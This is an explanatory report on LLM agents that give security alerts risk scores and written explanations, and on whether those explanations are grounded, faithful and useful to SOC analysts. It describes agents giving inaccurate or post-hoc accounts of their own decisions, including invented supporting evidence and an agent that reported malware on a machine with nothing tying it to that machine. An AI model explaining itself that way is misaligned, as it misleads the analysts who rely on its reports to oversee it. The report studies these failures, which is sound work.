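# Risk scores and written explanations from LLM agents for security analysts: are they faithful, and do they help?

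## Alerts, risk scores and explanations in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and investigates them. Most of its work starts from alerts, which detection software sends when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Security teams now pass part of this work to agents built on large language models (LLMs). Such an agent investigates an alert, gives it a risk score or verdict, and writes an explanation for the analyst who must act on it.

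A risk score and its written explanation can fail in several largely independent ways. The score may be wrong. The explanation may misstate the evidence or what produced the score. Even when both are accurate, the analyst may decide no better with them than without them.

### Alerts and triage

*11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the security operations centre (SOC) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. SOC teams typically have two to ten people and mostly work around the clock, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026).

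Security operations centres work from logs, which are records of sign-ins, web requests, program launches and changes to settings. The Australian government's practitioner guide, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), defines a security information and event management system (SIEM) as software or an appliance that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security purposes. Detection rules check the logs and raise alerts. An investigator, human or machine, then queries the same logs to find out what else happened around that time.

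*Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier-1 analysts see each alert first, judge whether it is justified and set its priority. Tier-2 analysts investigate in depth the alerts that tier 1 escalates. Tier-3 analysts look for unknown weaknesses and take the cases that tier 2 cannot resolve. Triage is the tier-1 decision to dismiss an alert or escalate it.

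Nearly all alerts should be dismissed. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a true attack, which they define as one that succeeded. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate.

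Benign triggers are difficult to handle because the detection rule has worked correctly, but the activity it detected is legitimate. One of the cases that Moosmann and colleagues put to analysts was a burst of port-scanning alerts from inside the network, caused by a scheduled run of the organisation's own vulnerability scanner. An analyst who looked the machine up in the asset database could close the case at once, but without that information there was good reason to worry. A stricter detection rule would not help much, since an intruder's scan can look the same in the traffic, so the investigator needs local knowledge. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report that SOC practitioners attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers.

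The exact shares will not carry over to a bank or a hospital, because the supercomputing centre runs an unusually open network and the count covers only network alerts. Of the 11 true attacks in the period, 4 could not be detected from the network alerts, so even perfect triage of the alerts would have missed them.

### Why the two errors differ in cost

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, note that an attack dismissed during triage can proceed undetected because a closed alert may get no further review, whereas a benign alert escalated to tier 2 takes up an analyst's attention. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the American retailer Target, where the SOC did not heed alerts that fired before the attack. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, SOC practitioners interviewed by Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026)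 describe their worry shifting from false alarms towards attacks missed through over-reliance on LLMs.

Needless escalations also take up analysts' time, and an agent that escalates whenever it is in doubt hands the triage work back to them. At 24,000 alerts a day, wrongly escalating one in a hundred would give that team of nine about 240 needless investigations a day.

Some researchers build the asymmetry into their metrics. In *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a study of LLMs that label program files as benign, suspicious or malicious, the main measure is triage balanced accuracy:

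$$tBA = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[v \neq \text{benign} \mid \text{malware}] + \Pr[v = \text{benign} \mid \text{benign file}]\right)$$

Here *v* is the verdict. Malware counts as correctly handled if the model calls it malicious or suspicious, because in both cases someone will look at it. A benign file counts as correctly handled only if the model clears it. The formula gives the two rates equal weight, so the effect of a single miss depends on the mix of files. With 10 malware samples and 1,000 benign ones, one missed sample lowers the measure as much as 100 needless escalations. With equal numbers of each, one miss lowers it as much as one needless escalation, though an SOC would be unlikely to consider the two equally serious.

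### What the agent hands over

An LLM by itself only turns text into text. An agent is a program that runs the model in a loop and lets it call tools. The model outputs a query, the program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and this repeats until the model produces a final report.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built such an agent inside a university SOC, where two of the researchers had worked as tier-1 analysts. For a typical alert, the agent checks an outside address against threat-intelligence services, queries the SIEM to find which internal machine contacted it, resolves that machine's network address to a device, and looks up the device's owner, with each lookup depending on the one before. Analysts had been doing this by copying values from one browser tab to the next, which took most of the time and left little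 spent on the final judgement. All the agent's tools are read-only, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems.

The decision agent is the component that reads the gathered evidence and returns the score or verdict, with its explanation. In simple systems, the same model also gathers the evidence. The output that reaches the analyst usually has three parts.

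The first is the score or verdict. A risk score can represent how likely an attack is or how serious it would be, which are different quantities. Rieger and colleagues asked eight LLMs to judge whether each of 178 alerts was a true or a false positive, and whether its priority was low, medium, high or critical. Several models caught most of the true positives, but their priority labels were much less reliable. *MARS* (2026), a malware-analysis system, instead uses a fixed formula to turn the model's list of claims about a file into a number. Two thresholds then divide files into benign, suspicious and malicious, with the upper threshold set at twice the lower. The number is neither a probability nor a priority, so a file with twice the score is not necessarily twice as likely to be malware.

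The agent then writes an explanation. Tsegai and colleagues see this as the reason to use a language model, since an analyst can inspect a stated rationale and override it. Many agents also recommend an action, such as disabling an account. Analysts treat these parts separately. In the university SOC, they often kept the agent's findings in the closing report but deleted its proposed action.

### A constructed alert

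The following case is constructed, and serves as the running example.

At 02:40, a finance employee's account signs in from a country where it has never been used before. Nine minutes later, the account creates a rule that forwards copies of incoming mail to another address. A detection rule matches the two events and raises an alert. The agent searches the SIEM and the company's records and finds that the employee has an approved trip to that country this week. The logs it retrieves do not include the forwarding address.

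A traveller may have created the rule to get her mail on a second account while she is away. A thief with her password might have created it to read invoices and payment requests. Her being abroad is consistent with both explanations. The travel record explains the sign-in but not the rule. Suppose the agent returns a score of 0.85, meant as the probability that someone else controls the account.

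### Four ways to judge an explanation

**Grounding** is the share of statements in an explanation that are supported by the evidence the agent had. If the evidence supports six of eight statements, the explanation is 75% grounded. A grounded statement can still be false if the evidence is wrong. For example, "she has an approved trip" is grounded even if the travel office entered another employee's trip under her name by mistake. A fully grounded explanation can also leave out relevant evidence, such as the travel record.

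**Faithfulness** is whether the explanation gives the actual reasons for the score. Testing this requires finding out what changes the score, for instance by deleting the forwarding rule from the evidence and running the agent again. Checking the explanation against the logs is not enough.

**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is grounded or faithful. It varies with the reader's expertise. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layman while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. A new tier-1 analyst and a ten-year veteran could differ in the same way over the forwarding rule.

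**Usefulness** is whether the analyst decides more accurately or faster with the output than without it. The closest term in Herrewijnen and colleagues is actionability, an explanation's capacity to help people make informed decisions and take effective action. Showing usefulness as defined here requires comparing analysts' performance with and without the output, because analysts may like explanations that don't help them.

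The constructed alert shows how far these can come apart. Suppose that the agent gives a high score to almost any alert on a finance account. Changing the country, or removing the forwarding rule, leaves the 0.85 where it was. The agent writes:

> The account signed in at 02:40 from a country it had not used before and created a mail-forwarding rule nine minutes later. An approved trip may explain the sign-in but does not explain the rule.

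This explanation is grounded, since the records support every statement in it. But it is unfaithful because it omits the department, which was the main reason for the score.

Now suppose a different agent, whose model filled the gap in the logs with an assumption that the rule sends mail outside the company. That assumption produced the 0.85; with an internal address on record, the score would have been 0.2. The explanation reads:

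> The score is high because the new rule forwards the employee's mail to an address outside the company.

This explanation is faithful, because it reports exactly what drove the score, but ungrounded, because no log supports it. Something similar happened in the university SOC. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's internet address, and a rule fired because some password-stealing malware uses such services. The alert's reference section linked to a page about one such malware sample as documentation. The agent looked the sample up, confirmed that it was malicious, and reported it as though it were on the machine, although nothing connected it to that host. This mistake plausibly drove the agent's malicious verdict, but nobody tested that.

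Back with the agent that reacts to the finance department, a third explanation might be:

> Repeated failed sign-ins from the same address before 02:40 suggest password guessing, and the forwarding rule is the usual next step for an attacker collecting invoices.

The text is not grounded, because the evidence contains no failed sign-ins, and it is not faithful, because the score was still based on the department. It may well be the most persuasive of the three because it describes a familiar attack from beginning to end, and an analyst near the end of a shift could easily accept it.

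An unfaithful explanation can still help an analyst with a single alert if every statement in it is true. The first explanation above would correctly lead the analyst to check where the forwarding rule sends the mail. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strong in such cases. The harm comes with later alerts, because after reading a few such explanations the analyst will believe that the score responds to odd countries and forwarding rules. She will then trust a low score on an engineer's account, even though the agent may have ignored both when scoring it.

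A correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation either, whether it comes from a model or a person. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases built from the SOC's own alarms, and asked for a decision and a reason. The decisions were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of the explanations gave the actual root cause. The sample is small and comes from one SOC, but human explanations are clearly not a gold standard for judging a model's. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can also give a wrong answer and explain faithfully how it got there. The agent that assumed an address was external would be an example if the address turned out to be internal.

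### A warning about the word "faithfulness"

Security researchers often write "faithfulness" when they are measuring grounding. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) presents a system that turns the output of an automated defence into incident reports. Its faithfulness score is the share of a report's individual claims that match a fact in the evidence. In the paper's tests, this measure of grounding rose from 0.68 to 0.92. The evidence includes a rationale for the defensive action, supplied by a separate explanation module. If that module misdescribed why the defence acted, a report that repeated the error would lose no marks for it.

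### Which studies answer which question

Checking whether a score is right requires cases with known answers. *MARS* compares scoring methods on files known to be benign or malicious, while Tsegai and colleagues replay recorded attacks and also examine how each agent investigated them. Audits compare explanations with a record. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), for example, an LLM judge rates each explanation from 1 to 5 against a description of the real attack, which tests whether the explanation is accurate more than whether it is based on what the model had seen. Testing faithfulness requires interventions, in which researchers change the evidence and observe how the score responds. The strongest test of usefulness is an experiment in which only some analysts get the output. Records from working SOCs show what analysts keep and delete,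 but seldom whether they made better decisions. Such field evidence is also scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, reviewed 87 core studies, of which only a small subset came from production or field settings.

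## How a decision agent turns evidence into a score and an explanation

The agent usually receives an alert as a short structured record with the name of the rule that fired, the account or machine involved, and the time. For the constructed sign-in alert, the record would hold the account name, the country, the new forwarding rule and the two timestamps. The agent has to look up everything else, including the employee's trip.

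### From the alert to an evidence record

The agent gathers evidence with its tools. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system with one tool that fetches a user's record, another that fetches details of a machine, and others that search the logs. Each tool returns its result in a fixed format.

Security products record the same facts under different names, so many systems normalise the results before weighing them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, do this in two steps. Their system keeps only the fields they consider critical for detecting threats, such as network addresses, processes and file hashes, and then translates each product's labels into one common list. This shortens the record, but the decision agent can't use anything the first step removed. If that step dropped mailbox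 settings, the forwarding address would be missing from the evidence even when the logs contained it. In Tsegai and colleagues' system, AIDA, the component that queries the SIEM and writes the evidence record contains no LLM, so no model interprets the results before they enter the record.

The agent then weighs the evidence, assigns a score and writes an explanation. Designs differ most in where the score comes from. A single model may read all the evidence and assign the score, a formula may compute it from a list of claims, a coordinating agent may set it after specialist agents report, or a conventional detector may supply it while the LLM writes only the explanation. Real systems often combine these approaches.

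### One model and a written rubric

In direct scoring, the model gets the evidence and a rubric that describes what the scores mean. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) contains a typical rubric, though it rates AI agents' actions rather than SOC alerts. The model receives the name of the tool an agent is about to use, a shortened version of the tool's inputs and some extracted features. It places the action in one of four bands: low (0 to 0.3), medium (0.3 to 0.6), high (0.6 to 0.85) or critical (0.85 to 1). Each band has a one-line description, such as "Safe operations with minimal potential impact" for low. The model returns a level, a score and a reason.

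A rubric like this says what a high score means, but it doesn't say how much any piece of evidence should count. Nothing in it helps the model choose between 0.65 and 0.80. It also describes consequences, so the 0.85 in the running example, which is meant as a probability, would mean something else on this scale. (It would also fall exactly on the line between high and critical.)

Suppose one model reads the sign-in, the forwarding rule and the travel record, and returns a risk score of 0.85 with a paragraph of reasons. The analyst can check the facts in the paragraph against the logs. She can't check a claim that the trip "somewhat reduces the risk", because no step of the process recorded how much the trip lowered the score. She also can't tell whether the employee's department influenced the score.

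### Claims and a formula

*MARS* uses claim-based scoring, in which the model only lists typed claims about the evidence and a fixed formula does the arithmetic.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula of this general kind, with most of its parts. The system it describes looks for malicious skills, packages of instructions and code that AI agents load to carry out particular tasks. An LLM agent tries out each skill in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Fixed rules, rather than an LLM, then pick out suspicious patterns from the records of these tests, but the arithmetic would work the same way on claims from an LLM.

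Each pattern starts with a base score of 40, 70 or 100 for low, medium or high severity. The detector multiplies it by a factor that depends on the type of evidence, and for some types it also applies a limit:

| Type of evidence | Multiplier | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related narrative with no concrete source | 0.45 | at most 25 |
| Supporting intent, not observed at runtime | 0.50 | at most 25 |
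| Unexecuted intent with too little sourcing or corroboration | 0.55 | at most 30 |
| Intent traced to a concrete source | 0.70 | none |
| Dangerous instruction traced to a source, but safely blocked | 0.85 | at least 85 |
| Behaviour observed in the sandbox | 1.00 | none |
| Observed behaviour that several independent records confirm | 1.15 | none |

The detector then combines the adjusted scores:

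$$S = \min\left(100,\; e_{\max} + 0.1\sum_{\text{others}} e_i + B\right)$$

The strongest pattern, $e_{\max}$, counts in full and the others count at a tenth of their value, so many weak signs can't easily outweigh one strong one. *B* is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent groups of evidence, but it doesn't apply if the sandbox has already observed malicious behaviour directly. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious, so a narrative with no source can't reach the threshold by itself.

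The same arithmetic applies to the constructed alert, with severities chosen for illustration and no bonus. The logs record the new forwarding rule (medium, 70) and the sign-in from a new country (low, 40). The model's output also includes a claim that the rule sends mail outside the company, which would be high severity (100), but no log supports it. The score for that claim is therefore reduced to 45 and then capped at 25. The total is 70 + 0.1 × (40 + 25) = 76.5. It would be 74 without the unsupported claim, and 100, the maximum, if a log confirmed an outside address.

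An analyst who sees this calculation knows that the guess about the address contributed 2.5 points. With direct scoring, the same guess could have moved the score from 0.2 to 0.85 without any record of its effect.

However, the formula doesn't subtract anything, so the approved trip can lower the score only if it changes which claims the model lists or how severe the model rates them before the arithmetic starts. If the model fails to account for the trip, the sum will still be correct and the explanation can still match it perfectly. The weights are also a matter of judgement. Truong-Le and colleagues call the score a heuristic summary, not a calibrated probability, and they did not test how sensitive it is to the coefficients.

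In their system, the formula's result goes to an Evaluator Agent, an LLM that also reads the static scan of the skill's files and the findings of other agents, then sets the final verdict and risk score. The multipliers and limits belong to the sandbox detector, so the final score is a case of direct scoring, with the computed score among the evidence. The Evaluator Agent is instructed to consider the skill's stated purpose, distinguish actions that happened from actions that the sandbox blocked, and cite evidence for its verdict. How it weighs its inputs is not public, because the researchers' institution restricts disclosure of the full prompts.

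One of the system's false positives, a skill called research-lookup, shows the problem this creates. The formula gave it 27.5, below the threshold of 35. The Evaluator Agent's report includes this figure and lists the skill's installation command twice, as a benign setup step with 100% confidence and as remote code execution with 92% confidence. The final verdict was malware, with a score of 92. The matching numbers suggest that the Evaluator Agent adopted the confidence of the most alarming finding, though a single report can't establish that. A reader can trace the score in a report on another skill, where the formula and the final score were both 100 and the rationale was that the sandbox score had crossed the threshold.

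On a test set of 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, the system's agents caught 54 malicious ones and raised 21 false alarms when they had only the skills' text to read. With the static and sandbox evidence added, they caught 68 and raised 5. The added evidence helped, but it is unclear whether the formula did, because the researchers did not compare it with a simpler way of presenting the same evidence.

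### Specialist agents and a coordinator

Some designs divide the investigation among several agents. An early example, *Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024), looks for employees who misuse their access. One agent splits the task into smaller checks, a second writes a small program for each check, and a third, the Executor, runs the programs and draws a conclusion.

The Executor sometimes contradicted its own checks, for example by finding that a user had downloaded malicious files but still calling the whole log benign. Song and colleagues therefore had two Executors exchange their reasoning in rounds until they agreed or reached a limit. On a widely used simulated dataset, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, this debate raised accuracy from 94.6% to 96.1% and cut the false-positive rate from 6.9% to 3.7%. Removing step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 70.6%. Song and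 colleagues credit the debate with more faithful explanations, but these figures measure detection, and an explanation may still misstate what produced the conclusion even when both Executors agree. The model is several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

CORTEX, from 2025, is closer to how a SOC works. One agent sorts the alert into one or more of seven workflows, such as anomalous cloud sign-ins, impossible travel, or newly created users. A specialist agent for each workflow queries the logs and applies a written criterion. For impossible travel, the criterion is whether two sign-ins were more than 500 miles apart with too little time between them. A coordinating agent combines the results and escalates the alert if any workflow escalates it.

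Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single agent that had the same tools, using investigations recorded in production SOCs. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed alerts and false alarms) of 0.78, and the single agent had 0.66. CORTEX used 23,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per alert and took a median of 152 seconds, while the single agent used 4,152 tokens and took 45 seconds. The comparison doesn't show whether the single agent would have matched CORTEX's score if allowed to work as long.

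The paper also reports that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. That would be surprising, because the escalation rule tends to add the workflows' false alarms together. If three workflows each independently escalate 10% of harmless alerts, the coordinator will escalate about 27% of them. The specialists may be accurate enough to make up for this. But the paper bases this rate on alerts that the system wrongly dismissed, which would normally count as misses, so it's hard to tell whether false alarms or misses fell.

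In the constructed case, the impossible-travel specialist would probably find nothing wrong, since the employee had time to fly. The sign-in specialist might escalate. None of the seven workflows covers mail-forwarding rules, so the most suspicious fact in the case might go unexamined unless the coordinator noticed it in the alert.

Because of the escalation rule, an explanation that names which workflow escalated gives the real reason for the verdict, at least at the workflow level. It gives less information about how the LLM applied the criterion within that workflow, and it can't cover checks that nobody ran.

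Producing a rating is harder for the coordinator than passing on an escalation. *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-agent system that assesses the security of whole organisations. One agent describes the likely threats and another examines the defences. A Risk Scoring Agent merges their findings, rates the likelihood and impact of each risk, and gives its reasoning. Its prompt needed more revisions than those of all the other agents combined, because it had to relate findings about broad types of attack to findings about particular settings.

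Gupta and colleagues compared the system's ratings with those of three certified practitioners for one 15-person company. The system rated seven risks, and they report that 18 of the practitioners' 21 severity labels matched the system's. But they also report that the practitioners flagged these risks only 17 times in total, and they do not explain where the other four labels came from. They call the agreement figure directional.

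All six agents read from and write to a shared record, so later agents can see what earlier ones found. The researchers say this improved quality more than any other change, though they ran no controlled test. The shared record also makes the model's input very long. On a smaller graphics card, where the model could take in only 4,096 tokens at once, none of 30 attempts finished.

The last agent in the chain writes the report. It evens out the tone and removes contradictions, which makes the report easier to read but can hide a disagreement the analyst should know about. Suppose one specialist thinks the trip explains the sign-in, while another thinks someone is probably using the forwarding rule to steal mail. A single smooth paragraph with a score of 0.85 would not show the analyst that the agents disagreed, or how the scoring agent settled it. She would need the specialists' own notes.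 Gupta and colleagues think the system's most dangerous failing is that it writes convincingly even when the information it received is wrong.

### A detector's score in an LLM's words

In the last design, a conventional detector produces the score and the LLM only explains it. *eX-NIDS* (2025) does this for network intrusion detection, and *DeepFaith* does something similar with the output of an automated defence.

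If the LLM gets only the score and the logs, it has to guess what the score was based on. For the constructed alert, it would probably write about the foreign sign-in and the forwarding rule even if the score was based on the department.

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) describes how much a score and its explanation can differ. The study's detectors learn from written records of ordinary working days, and they give a day a high score if the model predicts its text poorly. That can happen because the day was unusual for the worker, because the worker differs from the people in the training data, or because the record contains fields that are hard to predict, as a long random identifier might be. The score is the same in all three cases, though only the first is much of a reason for suspicion.

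It helps to give the LLM the detector's feature attributions, which estimate how far each input pushed the score up or down. *ExAI5G* (2026) does this for an intrusion detector on 5G networks and tests how well several LLMs put the attributions into words. In 20 test cases, one model scored 0.91 for what the paper calls faithfulness, apparently losing points because it sometimes confused inputs that raised the detector's score with inputs that lowered it.

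An explanation can mislead even when it translates the attributions correctly. The paper presents one explanation as a good example because it matches the attributions and adds security context. This explanation cites a high value of "tcp.stream" as a sign of an attack, and the paper praises its mention of many simultaneous connections. In Wireshark, the traffic-analysis program that uses this field name, tcp.stream just numbers the connections in a recording in order, so a high value means that the connection came late. The detector may well have learned when the attacks took place in its training data, and the LLM turned this into a plausible account of network behaviour.

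*NLLog* (2026) shows the analyst the attributions directly. It rewrites log records as plain sentences, scores them with a classifier, and lists up to 15 of the sentences, each with its signed contribution to the score. For the constructed alert, the list might show finance department (+3.1), forwarding rule (+0.4) and new country (+0.2). The analyst would see that the department contributed by far the most to the score, but not why the classifier had learned to give it so much weight. A list of numbers also takes more effort to read than a paragraph.

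An agent's decision can also depend on a detector's score. In CORTEX, the specialist for cloud sign-ins escalates when an existing risk score exceeds 1,000 and there is recent activity. Its explanation can correctly cite a score above 1,000, but the reasons for that score are in another program.

### Why the order of reasoning and score matters

A language model writes from left to right, one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Write *x* for the evidence, *s* for the score and *e* for the explanation. The probability of a given output then splits up differently depending on which comes first:

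$$\text{score first: } P(s \mid x)\,P(e \mid x, s) \qquad\qquad \text{explanation first: } P(e \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, e)$$

The score can depend on the explanation only if the model writes the explanation first. If it writes the score first, say 0.85, it then has to produce text that fits that number. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* uses this order, with the reason after the level and the score.

Many current models, however, write out some reasoning before the visible answer. A score at the top of the answer may then depend on reasoning the analyst never sees, while the explanation below it is a second account that the model wrote afterwards.

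LLMs often give better answers when they reason first. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026), models sorted items into categories with made-up names and entered the result in a form. Adding a required reasoning field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 percentage points where there was room to improve. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that models which did badly on mathematical problems when they had to fill in a form immediately recovered when they could reason freely first, while models with spare capacity lost little from filling it in immediately. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that LLMs that compare answers became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first. None of these experiments used security alerts.

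Some designers want the score before the explanation. In *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), an LLM grades answers about mobile network security and must give four sub-scores before a short rationale, so that the rationale cannot influence the scores. This order is reasonable for a grader, but a rationale written after the scores can only justify them.

Zhao and colleagues put the reasoning first and keep it short. Their model writes three to five bullet points about an alert and then a risk label from low to critical. To create the training examples, they had an LLM explain the classification of each alert in 10 to 15 steps, and kept the steps with the most relevance per token. They measured the relevance of a step $r_j$ to the correct label *y* as

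$$\text{Rel}(r_j; y) = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_{r_j}} \log P(y \mid r^{\text{full}}) \right\rVert_2$$

where $r^{\text{full}}$ is the full chain of steps and $e_{r_j}$ is the model's internal representation of one step. In words, a step is relevant if a small change to it would strongly affect the probability of the correct label.

The system graded risk correctly for 94.2% of alerts, compared with 90.1% for a model that wrote long chains of reasoning, and took 2.3 seconds per alert instead of 3.9. The short bullets can't explain the higher accuracy on their own, because the system also sends each alert to one of several specialised models. When the researchers replaced these with a single model, accuracy fell to 88.5%, below that of the model that wrote long chains. The saving in tokens is unclear because the paper reports it as 68% in one place and 29% in another.

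Bullets chosen for their relevance are not necessarily the reasons for the label. The researchers measured relevance in the model that helped prepare the training data, not in the one that handles alerts. The second model learned to write good bullets and then the right label, but it still has the alert in its input when it writes the label, so it could ignore its bullets without becoming less accurate.

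Experiments on other tasks suggest that models often settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions and examined their internal state just before they began to reason. On most tasks, a simple statistical test on that state predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The AUC was lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, only on a logical deduction task, where most of the models seemed to need the reasoning.

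Yet reasoning could also change answers that the models could reach without it. When the researchers inserted a misleading argument into a task about anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers. An alert that requires several lookups that depend on one another may be more like the logic task, while a familiar-looking alert may be more like the others.

An agent decides many times in an investigation whether to use a tool, and this decision can also come early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases read the decision from a model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning. By altering that state, they reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new decision in its reasoning.

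A stricter procedure makes the model commit to its evidence before scoring. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that when LLMs compared summaries, irrelevant labels affected both their rankings and their explanations. As a remedy, they had the model write notes with quotations from the source, locked the notes, and then had the model score the summaries from the notes alone. They report that this made the judgements considerably more stable.

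Under this procedure, the agent handling the sign-in alert would record the trip, the new country, the forwarding rule and the missing address before giving a score. It could not add failed sign-ins afterward to support a high score. But if it had settled on a high score before taking notes, it could still leave out the trip.

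## Matched comparisons of direct scoring and scoring from listed claims

Scoring from listed claims gives the analyst a calculation she can check, but the verdict may be worse than the one the model would have given directly. Testing this requires running both methods with the same model on the same evidence, as *MARS* does for 1,195 program files and six LLMs.

About half of the files are Windows programs and half are Linux programs, and about half of each group is malware. The malware comes from MalwareBazaar, a public collection. The harmless files include signed commercial software, unsigned open-source tools, installers and packages from the Linux distribution Debian. A collector extracts each file's structure, the system functions it imports, its digital signature, and readable strings such as web addresses and commands, without running the program. Both methods use the same stored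 copy of this evidence. With direct scoring, the model labels each file benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown.

### The formula

Each claim is a single statement about the file. The model gives it one of eleven categories and a severity from 1 to 5, and the formula adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_{c} w_{\text{category}(c)} \cdot m_{\text{severity}(c)}$$

The multiplier *m* is 0.55, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 or 1.5 for severities 1 to 5. The weight *w* is 2.2 for suspicious use of system functions, 2.0 for signs of persistence (ways for a program to survive a restart), 1.8 for scripts and commands, and 1.0 for network indicators such as web addresses. Signs that a file is harmless have a weight of −1.5, so this formula can subtract from the score, unlike the one Truong-Le and colleagues use for malicious skills. The weights are engineering judgements and were not learned from data.

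A file counts as benign if its score is below the lower threshold, $t_b$, and as malicious if its score is at least $2t_b$. Each model has its own $t_b$, chosen to maximize balanced accuracy (calculated as in *TRIAGE-CPG*) on 197 other files.

Suppose a model makes these four claims about a file (the example is constructed):

| Claim | Category | Severity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs a service that starts with the computer | Persistence | 4 | 2.0 × 1.25 = 2.50 |
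| Contains an unfamiliar web address | Network indicator | 2 | 1.0 × 0.75 = 0.75 |
| Imports functions that can write into another program's memory | Suspicious API use | 3 | 2.2 × 1.0 = 2.20 |
| Carries a known publisher's signature | Benign indicator | 3 | −1.5 × 1.0 = −1.50 |
| **Total** | | | **3.95** |

This list's score is 3.95. If Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the list, the file would be labeled benign, because the score is below that model's threshold of 6.100. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote it, the file would be labeled suspicious, because the score is above that model's threshold of 2.575 but less than twice as high. If Qwen3.5-397B wrote it, the file would be labeled malicious, because the score is more than twice that model's threshold of 1.750.

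In practice, each model would write a different list for the same file. Gemini's threshold is presumably high because its lists are longer or its severities are higher. A score of 3.95 therefore means little unless the analyst knows which model produced the claims, and an SOC that switches models has to find a new threshold.

The table does show that the verdict depends on the signature. Without it, the total would be 5.45, enough for a malicious verdict with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An analyst who doubts the signature can therefore see at once that she should check it.

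### Direct scoring was more accurate

Direct scoring beat claim-based scoring with all six models. The accuracy figures, too, count a "suspicious" label as correct for malware and wrong for a harmless file.

| Model | Threshold $t_b$ | Direct scoring | Claim-based scoring | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.100 | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.675 | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
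| GLM-5.2 | 3.025 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.750 | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 2.100 | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.575 | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is above zero for every model. These figures leave out files for which either method failed to return a usable answer, but counting the failures as errors doesn't change which method does better.

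The two methods sometimes made opposite kinds of error, and which one missed more malware depended on the model. On Windows files, claim-based scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash cleared slightly more of the harmless programs than direct scoring did (87.2% against 81.5%), but it flagged far less of the malware (57.7% against 99.3%). With Gemma4-31B, claim-based scoring raised the share of Windows malware flagged from 76.7% to 96.7%, but it also raised the number of false alarms from 5 to 82 out of 297 harmless files. An SOC that is far more concerned about missed attacks than wasted work might accept the extra false alarms.

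Direct scoring flagged more malware than scoring from listed claims in ten of the twelve combinations of model and platform. *TRIAGE-CPG* also tested eight models on the same 600 program files under one fixed procedure and found large differences between them. Changing only the model changed the balance between missed malware, false alarms and escalations.

Scoring from listed claims was 16.3 points more accurate than direct scoring with Gemma3-27B, a model outside the main six that its provider later withdrew, because the model's direct verdicts flagged so many harmless files. Listing claims may therefore help models that judge poorly when asked directly for a verdict, but one case is not enough to identify which models those are.

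### How hard were the files?

The files were easier to classify than these accuracies suggest. A simple classifier given only the type of processor each program was built for reached a balanced accuracy of 86.9% on the Windows files and 84.3% on the Linux files. Given four more facts, such as the file's size and whether it was signed, it reached 93.6% and 88.8%. Across the six models, direct scoring averaged 92.4% and 90.9%, and claim-based scoring averaged 79.0% and 82.5%.

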